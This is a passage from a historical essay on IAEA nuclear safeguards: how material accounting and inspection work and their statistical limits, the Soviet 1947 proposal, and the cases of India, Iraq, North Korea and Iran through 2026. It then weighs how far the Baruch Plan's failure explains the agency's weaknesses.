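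1. The government sets up a national accounting system and gives the agency an initial report of all its nuclear material. Inspectors check the report. Full safeguards begin when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so mines and ore mills fall outside them.
2. The government declares each plant and describes its design. The two sides divide the plant into material balance areas, zones in which staff can measure everything that enters, leaves and remains. They also agree on strategic points, the places where inspectors will take measurements or install equipment.
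3. The operator records each movement of material and periodically takes stock, usually once a year. The government reports the results to the agency.
4. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, then count, weigh and sample a selection of the material themselves. An operator who does not know which containers they will choose takes a risk by falsifying any of them.
5. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements in storage areas. If a seal is intact, inspectors need not measure its contents again.
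6. Inspectors return often enough to meet the timeliness goals. The standard ones are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for natural and low enriched uranium.
7. For each area, the agency calculates the material unaccounted for and the margin of error, then judges whether it can rule out diversion.

Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting plants with separated plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. They can make some visits unannounced. If the government's information does not settle a question, the agency can ask for a special inspection at other places, which requires the government's consent. The Board can tell the government to act without delay, but inspectors cannot force their way in.

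The agreement also caps routine inspection. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum in person-days is 30 times the square root of the number of kilograms it holds or the number it processes in a year, whichever is greater. For 7,000 kg this comes to about 2,500 person-days, or eight or nine people working 300 days each. The consultants of 1946 had cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one enrichment plant. Although the two kinds of plant differ, the gap is large, and it reflects both better instruments and governments' wish to limit the number of inspectors.

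A country can also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the agency how much material is involved and agree on procedures with it, but the agency has no right to approve or examine the military work. The country can also ask the agency to exempt small quantities, including up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, which is one significant quantity.

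The Statute's procedure for breaches still applies, but the Board can act without proof of diversion if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This puts some of the burden on the government to explain itself. After giving the government a reasonable opportunity to do so, the Board can report the case to the Security Council and use the Statute's other penalties. The government can take most disputes over its agreement to arbitration, but not a dispute over this finding.

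The IAEA has described itself as an international auditor whose assurances reduce the distrust that might lead a country to want weapons. The consultants of 1946 also feared such distrust, but thought inspection could not remove it. The assurance an audit gives depends partly on how accurately inspectors can measure nuclear material.

### Material accounting and its limits

The agency calculates material unaccounted for (MUF) from four measured quantities:

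MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg including waste, and ends with 118 kg. Its MUF is 2 kg. The missing 2 kg might be stuck in pipes, lost in waste, stolen, or just a measurement error. MUF can also be negative, when the plant seems to have more than it should.

Fuel rods at a power station are easy to check because inspectors can count them, but plants that handle material as a liquid, gas or powder are harder. For example, if a large reprocessing plant handles 7,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has a measurement error of 1 per cent, the standard deviation, or typical size of the error, is 70 kg.

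Inspectors must choose how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they set the threshold at 1.65 standard deviations, or about 115 kg, measurement errors alone will cause a false alarm about one year in twenty. But they will miss half of all thefts of exactly 115 kg, because the calculated gap is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. They have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it is at least 1.65 standard deviations above the threshold, which makes it 3.3 standard deviations in total, or about 230 kg (29 significant quantities).

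More frequent accounting makes a sudden loss easier to see, because less material passes through the plant between balances. In the table, the error stays at 1 per cent of what the plant handles in each period.

| Balance taken | Plutonium handled | Standard deviation | Reliably detected loss | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 7,000 kg | 70 kg | 230 kg | 29 |
| Monthly | 583 kg | 5.8 kg | 19 kg | 2.4 |
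| Weekly | 135 kg | 1.3 kg | 4.4 kg | 0.6 |

On these figures, a weekly balance would reveal the sudden loss of a single significant quantity. Real plants do less well because operators cannot empty the tanks and pipes every week. Staff have to estimate what is inside them while the plant runs, which adds errors that the table does not include. More frequent balances also bring more false alarms. If each balance had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a plant that took one every week would have two or three a year. Inspectors could reduce that number by raising the threshold, but they would then miss more real losses.

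Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who takes 1 kg a week would have 52 kg after a year, more than six significant quantities, and no single weekly balance would show it clearly. Inspectors can add up the balances over time. If the errors vary at random, they partly cancel out. Twelve monthly errors of 5.8 kg then combine to about 20 kg, so the yearly detectable loss falls to about 67 kg. But if the same badly calibrated instrument causes the error every month, the errors add up to 70 kg again, and frequent accounting doesn't reduce the yearly figure.

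In practice the accuracy varies between plants and has improved. In 1967 ten inspectors tested the agency's methods on ten tons of used fuel at West Valley, a reprocessing plant in New York State. The material unaccounted for was under 0.3 per cent of the total. At 0.3 per cent, 21 kg out of 7,000 kg would be unaccounted for, or between two and three significant quantities, even if nobody had taken anything.

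Cameras, seals and radiation detectors monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave a plant, such as doors, pipes and waste containers, and can detect a removal even when accounting cannot. Continuous recording also lets inspectors check whether a tank drained when the operator said it did. But a camera does not measure how much material has gone, and if it fails at a critical moment, inspectors may have to measure everything again. INFCIRC/153 therefore treats accounting as the fundamental measure and surveillance as an important complement.

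The one-month timeliness goal for separated plutonium is also longer than the seven to ten days in which a well-prepared state could turn the metal into bomb parts. FDD (2017), an American think tank, notes that in practice the agency's yearly evaluations give more weight to whether inspectors met the quantity goal than the timeliness goal.

NPPP (2014), a University of Texas research project, distinguishes diversion by a government from theft by workers inside a plant. The difference matters for the accounts because a government trying to catch a thief will help inspectors find the missing plutonium, while one diverting the material itself can use its control of the plant to hide the loss.

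An international owner would have faced the same errors in weighing and sampling as the IAEA. But the Atomic Development Authority's own staff would have run the plant every day, so a government could not have arranged a diversion through the operator. The Authority could also have stopped the plant when the accounts failed to balance, whereas the IAEA can only report that it cannot verify the result.

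### The Soviet proposal of June 1947

Many of these arrangements resemble what the Soviet Union proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 11 June 1947. Under that proposal, plants would stay in national hands, and an International Control Commission would periodically inspect them, check their accounts and stocks, and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt, who had helped write the case for rejecting the proposal, printed its text and compared it with the treaty in *A forerunner of the NPT?*

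| | Soviet proposal, 1947 | Non-Proliferation Treaty system |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Banned for everyone | Five countries keep theirs and promise to negotiate |
| Countries inspected | All members, including the United States and the Soviet Union | Members without nuclear weapons; the five choose what to open |
| Mines | Inspected | Not inspected |
| Access | Any plant that mines, makes or stores nuclear material | Agreed strategic points in declared plants |
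| Suspected violations | Special investigations | Special inspections with the government's consent |
| Penalties | Recommendations to the Security Council | Board finding, then report to the Security Council |
| Order of steps | Ban takes effect before inspection begins | Members give up weapons and accept inspection together |

The Soviet delegate ruled out continuous inspection, saying it would "become supervision and management". Western members of the Commission had been working out the details of the American plan for months and gave the Soviet proposal only a few meetings. They rejected it on 5 April 1948 by 9 votes to 2, relying on a statement by experts from Britain, Canada, China and France. The experts argued that the inspection scheme would not prevent diversion, offered no effective way to find secret plants, and had no provision for prompt enforcement. They also objected that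 the Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed before any inspection began.

Goldschmidt later wrote that the same arguments would have led to the rejection of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He was largely right about the three objections to inspection. IAEA safeguards detect diversion but cannot physically prevent it, the 1971 system had little power to look for undeclared activity, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto enforcement. The objection about timing does not apply to the treaty, because its members accept inspection soon after they join, and no country had to destroy its bombs first.

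The United States could accept in 1968 what it had rejected in 1948 mainly because it no longer had to give up its own weapons. Under the Soviet proposal, if inspectors had failed to find a Soviet bomb programme, the United States would have faced it without bombs of its own. The Soviet Union was in fact on its way to a bomb, having started its first reactor in December 1946. Under the treaty, if inspectors missed a bomb programme in another country, the United States would still have its arsenal. The danger was far greater for that country's neighbours, which had given up the right to nuclear weapons.

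Exempting the nuclear powers also removed the problem of past production. Inspectors could begin with countries that had made little or no plutonium, whose initial reports were much easier to check. In 1947 the American stockpile was small enough that Goldschmidt thought the government could not have hidden a significant number of bombs. By 1968 neither superpower could have shown convincingly that it had given up everything.

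In June 1947 Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the Soviet proposal had raised the odds of an agreement from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. Looking back, he wondered whether the West had missed a chance, since serious talks might have led to an early treaty with only two nuclear powers, each holding a few bombs. He also thought Soviet leaders might have made the offer because they were sure the West would refuse it. They later rejected a halt to producing bomb material, which they thought would preserve the American lead, so there is some reason to doubt that they would have settled for a few bombs in 1948.

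## How well inspection without ownership has worked

The consultants of 1946 expected the inspection of national plants to fail in several ways. They thought inspectors could not tell what the owner of a lawful plant intended, would struggle to find undeclared plants, and could not stop a government from seizing material on its own soil. The cases of India, Iraq, North Korea and Iran have each tested part of that forecast.

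### India's test of 1974

India's test is weak evidence of how well IAEA inspectors detect diversion, because they had no right to enter the CIRUS reactor, which made the plutonium. Canada had supplied the reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use. It started up in 1960 with a heat output of 40 megawatts, enough to make about 11 kg of plutonium in 300 days, more than one significant quantity. Indian engineers extracted the plutonium in their own reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, which outsiders did not inspect either.

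In 1971 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reassess its cooperation if India used Canadian supplies in a nuclear explosion. India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful, but the two governments had never agreed on what that word meant.

Safeguards on CIRUS would probably have delayed India's nuclear test but not prevented it. India could hardly have removed enough fuel rods for a bomb without inspectors noticing. But it had its own uranium and engineers, and it later built a larger reactor, Dhruva, which started up in 1985 outside safeguards.

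The suppliers concluded that they had to agree on terms. Seven of them began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members require IAEA safeguards on listed exports and are cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992 the group made comprehensive safeguards a condition of sale, which closed the gap India had used. In 2008 it exempted India from this condition, although India had tested five more devices in 1998.

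### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. During the 1980s, inspectors visited Tuwaitha, its nuclear research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to measure the fuel for its research reactors. They found none missing, including on their last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990.

Meanwhile, in other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium. The inspectors could go only to the agreed strategic points in declared plants. Iraq's main method used large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions, so that the lighter uranium-235 curved more sharply and landed in a separate collector. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as wasteful. Few people were watching for its revival, and export controls were not designed to catch it. The consultants had feared that inspectors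 would miss a factory that used an unknown process, but in Iraq the inspectors missed one that used a well-known process considered obsolete.

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Security Council required it to declare its nuclear weapons work and let the IAEA remove or destroy it. The agency's teams could now go anywhere. Iraq at first denied having a programme. That June, with help from a defector and American satellite pictures, inspectors found trucks carrying magnets for enriching uranium, and Iraqi guards fired over their heads. In September Iraqi officials kept a team in a car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand over documents on weapon design.

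Iraq had also planned to use the material that inspectors were counting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government ordered its scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel and quickly make one bomb from it. Inspectors visited about every six months, so Iraq might have prepared much of the material before anyone noticed. The attempt ended when the United States bombed Tuwaitha in January 1991. Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, the minister who had overseen the weapons programmes.

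Iraq therefore confirmed the consultants' forecast about secret plants, but later inspections there had a much better record. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States still invaded that month, and the American team that searched the country afterwards confirmed the inspectors' finding, concluding that the programme had ended in 1991. But the inspectors had worked in a defeated country under sanctions, with powers that no government had ever accepted voluntarily.

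### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Fischer notes that North Korea was the first test of some of the measures adopted after Iraq.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and had laboratories analyse the dust. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the ratio of the two in a particle shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to operations in three different years, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared and probably had more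 of it. The inspectors could not determine how much more, and estimates ranged from grams to several kilograms. As the AEC's analysts had expected in 1953, past production was the hardest thing to check, even for one small reactor.

American satellites had also photographed two sites that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. On 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the three months' notice ran out. In the spring of 1994 its engineers unloaded the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods without letting inspectors take the measurements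 that could have revealed the reactor's history.

The United States then negotiated for what the inspectors could not obtain, and in October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA staff stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze. The sealed fuel rods held perhaps 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, or about three significant quantities. Work also stopped on two much larger reactors.

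The agreement collapsed late in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, which the inspectors at Yongbyon could not have seen. North Korea expelled them, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, reprocessed the rods, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The agency had found the false declaration within months of its first inspection, about fourteen years before the test. Other governments used part of that time to negotiate a freeze, but they did not end the programme.

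### The Additional Protocol

Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when nuclear energy was going well and accepted a larger role for it when things went badly. The discovery in Iraq was one such case, and it led the Board to approve a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A government can sign this protocol in addition to its safeguards agreement. Comprehensive safeguards are mainly used to check whether declared material is still where it should be, while the protocol is meant to help inspectors judge whether a country has undeclared activities.

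| | Comprehensive safeguards alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and ore mills | Outside routine safeguards | Government reports their location and output; inspectors may visit |
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Not declared | Declared, with plans for the next ten years |
| Making centrifuge parts and other listed equipment | Not declared | Declared, along with exports |
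| Buildings on a nuclear site | Access to agreed points in declared plants | Government describes every building; inspectors may enter any, at two hours' notice if already on the site and otherwise 24 |
| Places the government has not declared | Special inspection, with its consent | Inspectors may ask to take environmental samples at a place they choose |

Inspectors exposed North Korea through environmental sampling. Enrichment and reprocessing plants release particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which settle on walls and equipment and survive most cleaning. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5 per cent and a particle is enriched to 60 per cent, the operator has to explain the difference. The IAEA made sampling routine at declared plants in 1996, and the protocol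 extended it to other places. However, inspectors cannot tell from a particle who brought it there, and a government can demolish a building or remove its soil before they arrive.

Access is still limited. Inspectors may visit to resolve a question or a doubt about whether a government's declaration is complete, but they may not search systematically. The government can control how a visit is conducted to protect commercial and military secrets. If it cannot open a place the agency names, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. Inspectors also need separate approval from the Board to sample air and water over a wide area.

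By the end of 2024 more than 140 states had an Additional Protocol in force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require one, and several states with important nuclear industries or ambitions had not signed, including Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other through a joint agency, and Brazil has argued that it should not take on new duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Egypt objects that Israel has no comprehensive safeguards. Iran signed in December 2003 but never brought its protocol into force.

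### Iran from 2002 to 2025

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA officials visited Natanz the following February. Under the rule Iran then followed, a government normally had to send the agency the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so digging the halls in secret was not clearly a violation. The agency's newer rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a government to send the design as soon as it decides to build.

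Other parts of the programme did break the agreement. Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it and had tested centrifuges with nuclear material at an undeclared workshop in Tehran. Swipe samples from the workshop and Natanz contained highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand foreign parts, and the agency later found that the evidence tended to support this for most of them.

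Iran applied its Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 until February 2006, when the IAEA Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions, but Iran continued. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, days after Iran had told the IAEA about it.

The strictest inspections were part of a deal that Iran made with the United States and five other powers in 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to stockpile no more than 300 kg of it, and it applied its additional protocol again from January 2016. Inspectors could also monitor uranium ore and centrifuge workshops, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the main limits until the United States left the agreement in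 May 2018. Iran began exceeding them the next year.

The protocol also let inspectors follow up on older suspicions. In 2020 Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reported that Iran had agreed to give inspectors access to two sites, and that they had taken environmental samples at one and would visit the other later that month.

Iran stopped applying the protocol and the newer design rule in February 2021, and two months later it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) says it then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and will not be able to recover this knowledge. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and reported the growing stock every three months, so other governments knew how close Iran was coming to bomb material. But nobody could rule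 out a hidden plant fitted with centrifuges that the agency had never counted.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities at several places. It also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

### Iran since the attacks of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA Director General's report of 4 June 2026, reports that the agency then withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency holds that a government cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

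The agency estimated the stock of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg and calculated the rest from operating records. If all 440.9 kg were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the separation work needed to produce weapons material.

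Nobody outside Iran has been able to check that uranium since. The Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections points at Isfahan* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, reported that the agency and Western governments believed most of it had survived. The agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but only in commercial satellite pictures. The IAEA normally checks highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it had not checked Iran's for 17 months.

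An agreement signed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 set out how inspections would resume. In November the Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had returned and visited many of the sites the attacks had missed (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board asked Grossi for more detailed reports on the uranium stock. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspections stopped once more. In June and September, Iran let inspectors return to the Bushehr power station, which uses Russian fuel.

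Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next morning, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. If Iran had not abandoned modified Code 3.1 in 2021, it would have had to give the agency the plant's design when it decided to build.

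On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with 2006, when the Council responded to a similar report with a demand and then sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral and joined Iran in condemning it, so the Council is unlikely to act. Iran's government denies any breach, and in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman blames the lack of access on the attacks.

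Iran has an argument that the designers of safeguards never had to answer. Inspectors record exactly where a country keeps its nuclear material, and two governments that had read the agency's reports bombed those places. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). It also asked for guarantees that information about its programme would stay confidential. This does not explain why Iran has refused to give even the written account of its uranium that its agreement requires, or why it was already limiting inspections before 2025.

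At a Board meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) quotes them as saying that no technical reason prevented access. *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026) reports that some Iranian politicians are considering leaving the NPT, as North Korea did in 2003.

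### The case that inspection failed

Critics can point out that inspectors alone stopped none of these four governments. India had kept them out of the plants that made its plutonium, Iraq hid its work from them, North Korea expelled them, and Iran has kept them out of important sites. Comprehensive safeguards also did not stop Libya from buying centrifuges or Syria from building a reactor.

| Country | Undeclared activity | Who exposed it |
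|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Enrichment and weapon design | Defector, satellites and post-war inspectors |
| North Korea, 1992 | Extra plutonium separation | IAEA sampling |
| Iran, 2002 | Natanz enrichment plant | Exiled opposition group |
| Libya, 2003 | Enrichment programme | American and British intelligence |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor near the Euphrates | Israeli intelligence, before Israel bombed it |

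Routine inspection made the first discovery in only one of these cases. In the others, inspectors learned where to look from spies, satellites or exiles, though they then helped establish the details. The 1946 consultants had predicted roughly this, and the Additional Protocol has done less to change it than its designers hoped. Of the countries in the table, only Iran applied the protocol for any length of time before its programme reached a crisis, and Iran could stop when it chose.

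The treaty also lets a member leave at three months' notice, so a government can lawfully build enrichment plants under inspection and decide about a bomb later. This is what the consultants warned about intentions, and it has come true to the extent that Iran accumulated most of what it needed for about ten bombs in plants that inspectors were visiting.

### The case that it worked

Defenders of the system point first to how few countries have nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy said the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, six countries had weapons or had tested a device, or seven counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Historians count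 about thirty governments that at least explored making a bomb, so roughly two thirds of them never built one.

The treaty's members have an even better record. More than 180 countries joined it as states without nuclear weapons, and North Korea is the only one of them known to have later built one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and South Africa joined only after taking its bombs apart. As far as anyone knows, no government has secretly made a bomb from material that inspectors were accounting for. Iraq tried as war approached, but ran out of time. North Korea had to openly expel the inspectors before it could use the sealed fuel rods.

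South Africa also showed that a government can prove it has disarmed. After it joined the treaty in 1991, it gave the IAEA the operating records of its enrichment plants, and inspectors checked some fifteen years of production. They found no sign that it had kept material back. American officials in the 1950s had thought this kind of check nearly impossible for the superpowers, but it was possible in South Africa, which had produced little material and whose government wanted to be believed.

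Inspection also gives governments warning. The IAEA's public accounts of Iran's uranium stock gave them years to negotiate, and the 2015 agreement relied on inspectors to check it. Governments decide how to respond to a warning. In North Korea they responded with a freeze, and in Iran with a negotiated limit and then, from 2025, with bombing, which ended the inspections that had produced the warning.

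### Security needs and what the record cannot separate

Fischer describes safeguards as largely shaped by events beyond the IAEA's control, and he links the good prospects of the 1990s to the end of the Cold War. In 1997 he wrote that the threat in Iraq and North Korea was "contained". He was right about Iraq, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

The small number of nuclear powers may also reflect how few governments thought their security required the bomb, and many cases fit this explanation. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build bombs but relied on American protection. Brazil and Argentina gave up their competing programmes as relations between them improved. South Africa dismantled its bombs as the fighting on its borders was ending and its government was preparing to give up white minority rule. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea each faced an enemy it thought conventional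 forces and allies could not deter.

Security does not explain everything, though. The United States stopped South Korea and Taiwan from pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s partly by threatening to withhold protection and nuclear supplies, and it learned of their weapons work through inspections and intelligence. Controls also made a bomb slower and more expensive to build for governments that wanted one. Iraq spent years and a great deal of money on an obsolete method of enriching uranium with magnets, partly because it could not buy enrichment plants.

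The number of nuclear powers does not show how much credit inspection deserves. Countries that did not want the bomb had little reason to refuse inspection, so the good record of the treaty's members partly reflects who joined. Kennedy was describing a danger, and nobody can say how many countries would have built bombs without the treaty. Successful deterrence also goes unrecorded, because a government that considered diverting plutonium and decided that inspectors would notice has no reason to admit it. Violations that nobody detected are missing from the record too.

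## How far the Baruch Plan's failure explains the IAEA's limits

India, Iraq, North Korea and Iran all took advantage of limits that governments had placed on the IAEA. The agency runs no fuel plants, has a restricted right to look for hidden nuclear work, and depends for enforcement on a Security Council where five governments hold a veto. One explanation traces these limits to 1946, when the United States proposed international ownership and won no agreement. On this account, governments learned to ask for less and then wrote a weak Statute. This implies that a different first proposal, bolder or more modest, would have led to a stronger agency.

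Alternatively, the same causes may have defeated the Baruch Plan and weakened the Statute. If governments in both periods distrusted each other and disliked foreign inspectors, the plan's failure in 1946 was an early sign of the problem and explains little about what followed.

### What officials learned from 1946

American interest in international control fell after the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, as NuclearPolicy101 notes, but the effect of the rejection is hard to separate from that of the Soviet bomb. Truman had announced the Soviet test about four months before January 1950, when Dean Rusk was weighing "something different" from the UN Plan, and American delegates softened their position on ownership and the veto only after the announcement. The failed talks might have persuaded officials to lower their demands, but they did not create the hidden stocks of plutonium that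 made abolition so hard to verify.

The French proposal of 1952 is a clearer case of learning from failure, because French officials offered continuous inspection as a second-best option that they hoped would be more widely accepted.

The political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, whom Ozga quotes, held that the value of safeguards depends largely on their acceptability and credibility. Roughly, a system is acceptable if governments will join it, and credible if they can rely on it to reveal or prevent violations. Ozga argues that the Baruch Plan was credible but not acceptable, and that governments later gave up credibility to win acceptance.

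The AEC's papers support her. Its staff had changed their minds about what other governments would accept, but not about what effective control required. A paper of December 1955, written during the Statute talks, called for inspections without notice, aerial surveys, environmental monitoring, customs checks, and a watch on electricity use and large construction projects. A medium-sized reprocessing plant would need 40 resident inspectors and 12 to 16 guards. AEC officials also thought fuel fabrication and reprocessing were so dangerous that the international agency should run them itself.

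Acceptability and credibility also affect each other, so governments were not simply trading one for the other. No plan could have been credible without Soviet participation, however good its inspectors. Ozga observes that weak controls also led to crises, after which governments reconsidered what they would accept. Iraq's hidden programme had this effect in the 1990s.

### Why the Statute came out weak

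In 1956 the United States fought for agency control of plutonium and for safeguards on natural uranium, and compromised only when India and its supporters resisted. A bolder demand on either point would probably have met the same resistance.

The Americans also had their own reasons for limiting the agency. According to Ozga, they rejected any plan to make it the world's only nuclear broker because that would have undercut their bilateral deals. They did not want serious inspection of their own plants, which made it hard for them to demand it of other countries.

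The agency's planners put off problems that they expected to grow. An AEC working paper of December 1953 suggested that if the agency later took on disarmament, enforcement might require changes to the Security Council veto, or weighted voting in the General Assembly. AEC staff thought violations would matter little in the agency's early years. British and American officials expected the controls to lose their effect over time, since countries that no longer needed aid could evade them. They thought the nuclear powers would have to accept disarmament themselves before that happened.

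The Statute explains only some of the IAEA's later weakness. *Negotiating supranational rules* (Forland 1997) points out that the Statute and the Non-Proliferation Treaty set only the principles of safeguards, and that the Board worked out the procedures under the Statute between 1959 and 1965. By 1964 the Board had extended its first rules (1961) from small reactors to large ones without any change to the Statute.

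Fischer recalls that Ralph Bunche of the UN, on a visit, said the Cold War was fiercer in the IAEA's boardroom than at the UN itself. In 1958 the Board met six or seven times, often for a week, and argued about who should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. Once relations between Washington and Moscow improved in the 1960s, the Board needed only two main sessions a year, of two days each.

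Roehrlich (2018), in *Negotiating Verification*, also places the important changes after the Statute. Using newly opened IAEA records, she finds that safeguards became central to diplomacy only in the late 1950s and 1960s. At the start of the nuclear age, most people had thought them too weak to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She also argues that the setting and procedure of the negotiations affected the results. If so, the way the Board worked in Vienna helped shape the safeguards system years after the Baruch Plan failed.

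### The American reckoning of 1955–56

American officials knew they were building a weak system. At the UN's Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in August 1955, American participants repeated earlier doubts about safeguarding large reactors and reprocessing plants. *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019), a reader's summary of the AEC's official history, records a fear that inspection might be impossible at plants that handled nuclear material as a liquid.

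The Vitro study, which the AEC commissioned, estimated that even with a 90 per cent probability of detection, a country could divert enough from a power reactor to build a bomb within five years, as Ozga reports it. The estimate makes more sense if inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of noticing only losses above a certain size, and the government kept each theft smaller than that. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching every theft, a government that stole once a year would escape detection for five years with a probability of only 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, assuming the chances were independent.

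A reactor with a heat output of 500 megawatts makes about 135 kg of plutonium in 300 days. A government that took 1.6 kg a year would have 8 kg, one significant quantity, after five years. That is 1.2 per cent of the reactor's output, which would be hard to tell from measurement error in a plant whose accounts are accurate only to about 1 per cent. The government would probably take the plutonium during reprocessing, because inspectors can count the fuel rods while they are whole.

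An AEC task force on safeguards concluded in December 1955 that the United States had given little or no thought to diversion while trying to win customers away from less restrictive Soviet and British offers. The greatest possible assurance required giving inspectors access to every facility and to national records, which the task force considered an unprecedented intrusion on industrial and personal privacy. According to Touran, it also conceded that any large country determined to build a nuclear arsenal could do so.

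AEC officials still decided not to abandon Atoms for Peace. Like John Hall, they expected that the Soviet Union, Britain or Canada would otherwise take over as the leading exporter.

They were right that Britain would export on looser terms, but the Soviet Union was a weaker competitor than they feared. Ozga reports that nearly all early Soviet agreements covered projects of 2,000 kilowatts or less, and that customers complained about delays, high prices and unreliable equipment.

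Britain and Canada were allies of the United States and already discussed safeguards with it, so the three governments might have agreed on minimum terms and refused to sell on weaker ones. But each wanted exports, and they had traded with one another without safeguards, which made it harder to demand strict terms from other countries.

None of these reasons for continuing came directly from the Baruch Plan's failure, but the failure had made the competition possible. In 1946 there were no commercial reactors, and an international owner would have left no room for rival exporters. By 1955 there were several rival exporters, and Ozga argues that each new national programme made later control harder because it added material for inspectors to verify and an industry with something to lose. On this view, the delay did more damage than any lesson officials drew from the failure.

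### What the founding governments wanted

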